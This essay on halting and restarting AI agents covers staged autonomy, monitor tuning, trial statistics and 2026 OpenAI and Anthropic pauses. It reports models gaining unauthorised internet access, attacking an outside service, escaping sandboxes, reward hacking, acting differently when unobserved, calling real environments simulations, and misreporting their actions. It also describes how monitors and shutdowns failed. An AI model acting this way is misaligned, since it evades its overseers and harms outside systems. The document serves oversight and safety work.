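Staff can also do the agent's work by hand while it is halted. *Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends ranking the tasks that depend on agents and writing step-by-step manual instructions for the most important. Each set of instructions should include the conditions for switching to manual work, for example when an agent's error rate stays above 50% for 15 minutes, and the conditions for returning the work to the agent. Staff should keep copies they can read even if the agent's systems are down. AWS also recommends talking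 through the procedure every quarter and practising it in full twice a year.

If an employee needed one minute for each of the 6,580 deletions in the customer database, doing them by hand would take nearly 110 hours. The manual procedure should therefore cover only what cannot wait, such as merging two records for a customer who is on the phone. The company also has to keep enough people who remember how to do the work, which becomes harder the longer the agent does it well.

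A request for confirmation can expire. If nobody answers within, say, four hours, the harness cancels the request and the agent stays halted until somebody asks for a new review. This keeps reviewers from approving plans based on old data and clears abandoned requests from the queue. It also means some useful work never gets done, so the person who wanted it should get a message when the request expires. Expiry is harmless only if the agent is already in a safe state. If a car has stopped in a junction and its request expires, it should pull over, because staying there would keep the road blocked.

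### False halts and the temptation to bypass review

People who face many false halts will look for ways around the review. They may write a rule that approves every restart, run the agent under an account the monitor does not watch, or switch the monitor off. A strict procedure could then leave a company less safe than a looser one that people follow. The British rail industry worried about this when it declined to make its automatic brakes stricter. Even without such workarounds, habit makes people approve requests too readily.

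Engineers can tune a monitor to interrupt less often, as OpenAI did with the one it described in July 2026. The company aimed to do this "without weakening the safeguards", and it had seen no serious circumvention of them in the several weeks since it restored access. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's post gives no rates of false halts or missed faults before or after the tuning, so outsiders cannot tell whether the monitor now misses more faults. If it does, OpenAI may also have seen fewer of the faults that occurred.

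Suppose a company runs 2,000 agent tasks a day, of which 40 (2%) are faulty. As in the earlier illustration, its monitor halts 90% of the faulty runs and 5% of the sound ones. Engineers then raise the threshold for a halt, and the monitor now halts 80% of the faulty runs and 1% of the sound ones.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False halts a day | 98 | about 20 |
| All halts a day | 134 | about 52 |
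| Chance that a halted run is faulty | 27% | 62% |
| Average wait with one reviewer | 134 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Faulty runs missed a day | 4 | 8 |

With the tuned monitor, reviewers find a real fault in most of the cases they open, which gives them a reason to keep looking, and nobody waits two hours. But twice as many faulty runs finish unnoticed, an increase of four a day. The change is clearly worth making for agents that write drafts. For agents that delete customer records, the extra undetected faults could easily cost more than a second reviewer, who would cut the original wait to about 3 minutes without any change to the monitor.

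A better monitor can reduce both false halts and missed faults, for instance by evaluating the whole session instead of a single command. To check whether a change does this or only raises the threshold for halting, the company can replay past runs through both versions and count each kind of error separately. The past runs should include some that the old monitor never halted, or the test cannot reveal faults that both versions miss.

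The count also depends on the reviewers, who decide which past halts were false. A reviewer in a hurry may mark a real fault as a false halt to clear the queue, and engineers who trust that label will tune the monitor to ignore similar faults. Before any tuning, someone who isn't responsible for clearing the queue should re-examine a sample of the halts that reviewers marked false.

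## Returning autonomy in stages, and how AI companies did it in 2026

The operator has permitted only 500 of the 6,580 planned deletions because the corrected rule has so far run only on a copy of the database. This keeps the damage small if the rule goes wrong on the live database, and a successful run would give the operator some evidence for permitting more. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also returned autonomy to halted systems in stages, in cases where more was at stake than a customer list.

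### Five stages

| Stage | What the agent may do | The customer-records agent | What justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read chosen logs and answer questions, as in safe mode | Explains how it matched customers | The operator knows the cause |
| Propose | Draft actions without carrying them out | Lists 6,580 deletions under the new rule | A check on the copy finds no relatives on the list |
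| Act with approval | Carry out each action once a person permits it | Deletes 50 records, one approval at a time | The database log shows those 50 deletions and nothing else |
| Act within a narrow scope | Act alone, with limits on amount, tools and time | Deletes 500 records before 17:00 and sends no email | Somebody compares all 500 with the backup and finds no mistake |
| Full scope | Use all the powers its task needs | Deletes the rest and notifies the sales team | No further stage, but the monitor stays on |

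Resumption begins when the agent is allowed to act within a narrow scope. The operator's first confirmation covers 500 deletions and no email, so the agent needs a new confirmation before it returns to full scope.

The operator should write down the test for moving to the next stage before the current one begins. If one of the 500 deletions turns out to be wrong, an operator who has set no test and wants the job finished can easily decide that one mistake in 500 is good enough. It may be, but that is easier to judge fairly before the result is in.

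The test should also cover the monitor, which reacted late last time, and nobody has found out why. The operator can plant a few relatives in the list on the copy and see whether the monitor halts the run. If the monitor doesn't, the agent should stay at its present stage, even if it does the deletions well.

Approving each action is useful only for a short time. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people refused fewer dangerous requests once they had seen 50 or more, so an operator approving all 6,580 deletions one by one would probably stop reading them long before the end.

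The monitor, the operator, a salesperson who notices a missing customer, or the agent itself can return the agent to read-only at once, without permission. Waiting for a manager's approval could mean losing more records, while an unnecessary return to read-only loses only a few hours. The agent should go straight to read-only instead of dropping one stage, because nobody knows yet how serious the new fault is. If it was a false alarm, the operator can confirm a return to the previous stage without repeating the trials.

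### The half-open circuit breaker

Software engineers use an automatic version of this staged return, called a circuit breaker. It sits between a program and a service it calls, such as a payment provider. While the breaker is closed, it lets requests through and counts the failures. After, say, five failures in a row, it opens and blocks every request, which gives the service time to recover. After 30 seconds it becomes half-open and lets three trial requests through. The breaker closes if all three succeed, but if one fails, it opens again and the wait starts over.

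An agent with a narrow scope is like a half-open breaker. In both cases the trial is small, and a failure ends it without anyone's approval. But the breaker's timer is a poor model for a safety halt, because waiting does not correct a faulty matching rule.

A breaker can also detect immediately whether a trial request worked, because a failed payment request returns an error or no answer. But the database returned a success status for all 180 wrong deletions. A breaker using those statuses would have given the agent full scope, so somebody has to compare the deleted records with the backup.

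### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the agent gets a share p of its deletions wrong, and each deletion is independent of the others. The chance that n deletions in a row are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

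p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean deletions, the bound is therefore about 3/300, or 10 wrong deletions per 1,000. The agent may make no mistakes, but an agent that made 10 per 1,000 would still complete 300 clean deletions about one time in 20, so the trial is weak evidence against an error rate that high.

| Clean deletions | Upper bound, per 1,000 | Wrong deletions possible among the rest of the 6,580, at that rate |
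|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58 | 380 |
| 300 | 10 | 62 |
| 500 | 6 | 36 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 4 |

The company can probably accept 36 wrong deletions, because it has a backup and the old rule would have removed hundreds of relatives. But reducing the bound to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean deletions, nearly half the job, so a live trial is a poor way to find rare mistakes. The company can check all 6,580 pairs on the copy without harming anybody, then use the live trial to find what the copy doesn't show, such as a customer who changed their details this morning.

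By the same formula, a circuit breaker's three successful requests give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. That is good enough for calls to a payment provider, because nearly every request fails during an outage and a wrong guess wastes a few seconds.

Several deletions may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an old import gave 200 customers the same placeholder date of birth. A father and son who share a first name and an address would then match on every field. If the list is sorted by account number, all 200 customers could be near the end, and the first 500 deletions would include none of them. The operator should shuffle the list before approving it.

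The bound also assumes that the person checking notices every mistake. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean deletions count as 150, and the bound doubles to 20 per 1,000. If they find one mistake in 500 deletions, the bound rises from 6 to about 9 per 1,000. The operator will then probably correct the rule again, which restarts the count from zero because the earlier deletions tested a different rule.

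### An agent that behaves differently when watched

A clean trial shows how often the agent errs only under the trial's conditions. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes when somebody approves each step, but gets 20 in 1,000 deletions wrong when working alone. After 3,000 clean deletions with approval, the calculated upper bound on its error rate would be 1 in 1,000, but the true rate after resumption would be 20 times higher. More deletions with approval would make the operator more confident in the bound, even though it doesn't apply to the agent working alone.

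This can happen without any deceit, because an agent that waits for approval works in small steps and gets frequent corrections. But a model may also recognise that it is in a test or that people can see its answers. Anthropic later assessed incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. When it questioned one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, about what it had done, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

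Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing in about 30%. The newer models were willing only after stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better in the real world, or they might find reasons to call that a simulation too, as Mythos 5 had done. An agent that recognises a test may therefore behave either better or worse in it. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results generalise.

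The operator can make the trial resemble normal work, and can check a random sample of deletions after full scope returns. The simplest option is to keep the monitor on permanently, so that the agent's conditions change less when it moves up a stage, but this costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

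### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI used a version of this staged approach to bring back a long-running model whose internal use it had paused before July 2026. It found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained the model to do better. It also turned the failures into new tests, and reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in actual use. It restored limited access inside the company only after replaying past failures under the new safeguards.

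A replay is a good test of whether a repair deals with the known fault, but it gives much less evidence about new faults, because the safeguards were developed from the same period of use as the replayed cases. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original conduct, because models behave partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. A clean replay may therefore mean only that the model did not attempt the bad action this time.

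OpenAI says only that the set of replays was small. Even 30 independent replays with no serious miss would leave an upper bound of about 10% on the rate of serious misses.

One of the missed actions that OpenAI judged low in severity was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine. A restart test should grade such a command by what it would have done, because a similar command may not time out.

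Limited access was therefore appropriate given the evidence. OpenAI does not say how many sessions the model ran in the weeks after the restart, so outsiders cannot use the absence of serious circumvention since then to calculate an upper limit on how often it happens.

### The August pause

After its test agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. Its staff then examined each training or testing job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

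OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behaviour. Work involving Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, had to meet the strictest requirements, and many of those workloads remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

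Reviewing jobs one by one is slow, but it suits jobs that differ in what they can access. A single confirmation for all of them would have released the riskiest job along with the safest. Restarting safety work first also makes sense because its results can inform later restarts, though a safety test that uses a dangerous model can be as risky as any other job.

OpenAI gives a rough account of the conditions a workload had to meet, such as stronger isolation and fewer standing privileges, but does not say how many workloads it reviewed, how many it refused, or who approved each one. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers applied the conditions well.

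### The halt of 20 September

On 20 September an internal research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. Singh's Reuters report, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives the date as 2 September, which appears to be a misprint. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, published on 26 September, places the incident on the previous weekend.

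According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI allows 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm for its most severe alerts. If this was one of them, the run continued for two hours past that limit.

As at Salem, the people deciding whether to restart needed to know why the safety equipment had failed as well as why the model had misbehaved. The Tribune reports that OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. But neither the Tribune nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains why the shutdown failed, so readers cannot tell whether the improvements addressed the cause.

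Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet.

This is better evidence than a review on paper, because the attackers in the test resembled the models that the environment has to contain. The test found flaws almost everywhere, which suggests that more remain. According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. There could still be a route that is difficult to exploit, or an obvious one that the monitors would report. In September, the run continued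 for hours after an alert, so monitoring an obvious route offers little protection unless the shutdown works.

OpenAI restarted with a narrower scope than before. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and agents use an "offline world" of stored web pages instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI plans to keep this limit until better safeguards justify wider access, but it did not describe those improvements or publish a test for moving to the next stage.

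OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It could have announced the restart on 1 October and described the software flaws later. Delaying those details can be reasonable while software makers repair flaws that others could exploit.

According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. They had found the weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, so their report neither confirms nor refutes the October restart.

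### Safety cases as a condition of restart

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. For the customer-records agent, a short safety case might claim that 500 deletions are acceptable because the new rule excludes relatives, the credential expires at 17:00 and errors can be repaired from the backup. Each part would cite evidence that a reader can check.

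On 28 September, three days before it restarted training, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says the company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. If OpenAI applied the rule strictly, a run with a missing safety argument would stay halted, and staff would not have to prove danger to stop it.

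The guidelines recommend a live monitor that detects as much misconduct as possible, and an alert that calls a member of staff and automatically pauses the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, and tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. This tracking addresses the weakness in watched trials. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and do not apply to a company that uses the finished model.

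Forkast reported that an automatic pause failed on 20 September, so a good safety case for the next run would include a test in which the pause works. The Straits Times and The Tribune do not mention a safety case in their accounts of the October restart.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models move from research to internal use to public release, with a safety review required before each step. The company evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how well the model will behave. It relies more on alignment as access widens.

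These stages resemble those for the customer-records agent, and a model can fail to advance. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at telling users what it had done and at staying within its authority, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hopes to train new models from the same base, much as an operator might return to a checkpoint from before the fault. The blogger doubts the safety-case guidelines would be enough, but thinks fully implementing them would be a great improvement.

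OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to advance a model, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group, which consists of company leaders, recommends safeguards for deployment, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. If restarts follow the same pattern, the people who confirm them are also harmed by delay. OpenAI says its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

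Common rules could reduce that pressure, because a company that waited would no longer fall behind one that didn't. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each agreed level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce this. They also suggest measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures for this, because the figures come from the company's internal code.

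### Anthropic's pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was earning rewards in training without doing its tasks as intended. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training, restarted from a checkpoint that predated this behaviour, and changed the training tasks. If the tasks had stayed the same, the model would probably have learnt the same tricks again after the rollback.

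In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. An environment is a task plus the software that scores the model's work. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments for faults, and each of these had to be fixed and given a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

Even so, some human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from the automatic monitors as false, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

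The pauses that followed the unauthorised access reported on 30 July had a different purpose. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August, it had restarted only some of the paused work.

| Work | Position on 31 August | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Resumed after a brief pause | A new program blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person, and high-risk tests have stronger isolation |
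| External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed | New practices cover isolation, clear limits and live monitoring |
| Most reinforcement learning | Resumed | A similar monitoring program covers the higher-risk environments that were paused |
| Some high-risk environments | Still paused | Staff have to review them by hand |
| Other high-risk environments | Still paused | They need an updated version of the monitoring program |

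Anthropic explains these grounds clearly enough to show what has to happen before each remaining part restarts. It also changed the monitoring program for training so that it would not reward the model for evading detection. Anthropic does not say how many environments stayed paused or who permits them to resume.

The new practices for external evaluators include testing the sandbox before the evaluation itself. The evaluator has the model probe the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, and tells it to stop and report if it gets out. Evaluators should also check the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for other ways to finish it.

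Anthropic restarted the evaluations before it had finished studying the models' conduct. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later concluded that the models had also misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had acted recklessly. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It looked for the source of the biased reasoning in the models' training but found no definitive cause.

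Anthropic's search for affected runs had also been incomplete. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company found that incident in August while preparing records for METR, before METR had reviewed anything. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The new live monitors reliably caught the recorded incidents in Anthropic's tests, which supports the decision to restart with them in place. Anthropic's other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat it as having no real stakes.

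Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, Anthropic told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incident, so the delay counts as a planned pause rather than a safety halt.

### The restarts compared

| Restart | Cause found | Evidence shown | Who confirmed | Scope | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | In part: it remembered instructions less well in long sessions | Replays of a few past failures | Nobody named | Limited internal use | None reported |
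| OpenAI in August | Gaps in isolation and monitoring | New requirements, but no results for each workload | Nobody named | Workloads that met the requirements | METR and Redwood assessed the July incident, not the restart |
| OpenAI on 1 October | A configuration error; press accounts give no reason for the failed shutdown | Agents' attempts to break out, and repairs | Nobody named in press accounts | Training and internal use without live internet | METR and Redwood had not verified repairs from an earlier review |
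| Anthropic's cyber evaluations | A configuration error, but no definitive cause of the biased reasoning | Transcript scans and new monitors | Nobody named | Tests under new isolation and monitoring rules | METR agreed to investigate after the restart |
| Anthropic's training environments | Weaknesses in monitoring | A new monitoring program, without error rates | Nobody named | Most environments, with some high-risk ones paused | None reported for the restart |

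OpenAI used METR and Redwood's assessment of the July incident in its own analysis. Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Both arrangements allow outsiders to correct a company's account of what happened, but neither required their approval before a restart.

The companies knew more about how their models had got out than about what caused the attempts. They knew too little to restart by the standard the NRC set after Salem. That standard may be too strict for AI training, because a company that waited for a full explanation might never restart. Anthropic searched for the cause of its model's reasoning and did not find one. Restarting without knowing the cause is easier to defend when the controls work regardless of the model's intentions, as the lack of an internet connection does, and when the scope stays narrow until the company learns more.

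The September halt is a warning against relying too heavily on those controls. Fortune's summary of Kahn's report describes the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack as insufficient. The August restart had depended on those upgrades, and a second halt came about a month after OpenAI announced the restart. OpenAI then moved down a stage by removing all internet access, which was a sensible response to a failed trial.

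Outside checks need not delay such a restart for long. METR and Redwood know which weaknesses they found, so they could retest them after the repairs. This would test those particular repairs instead of relying on OpenAI's assurance about them, though it would not show that the whole system is safe.
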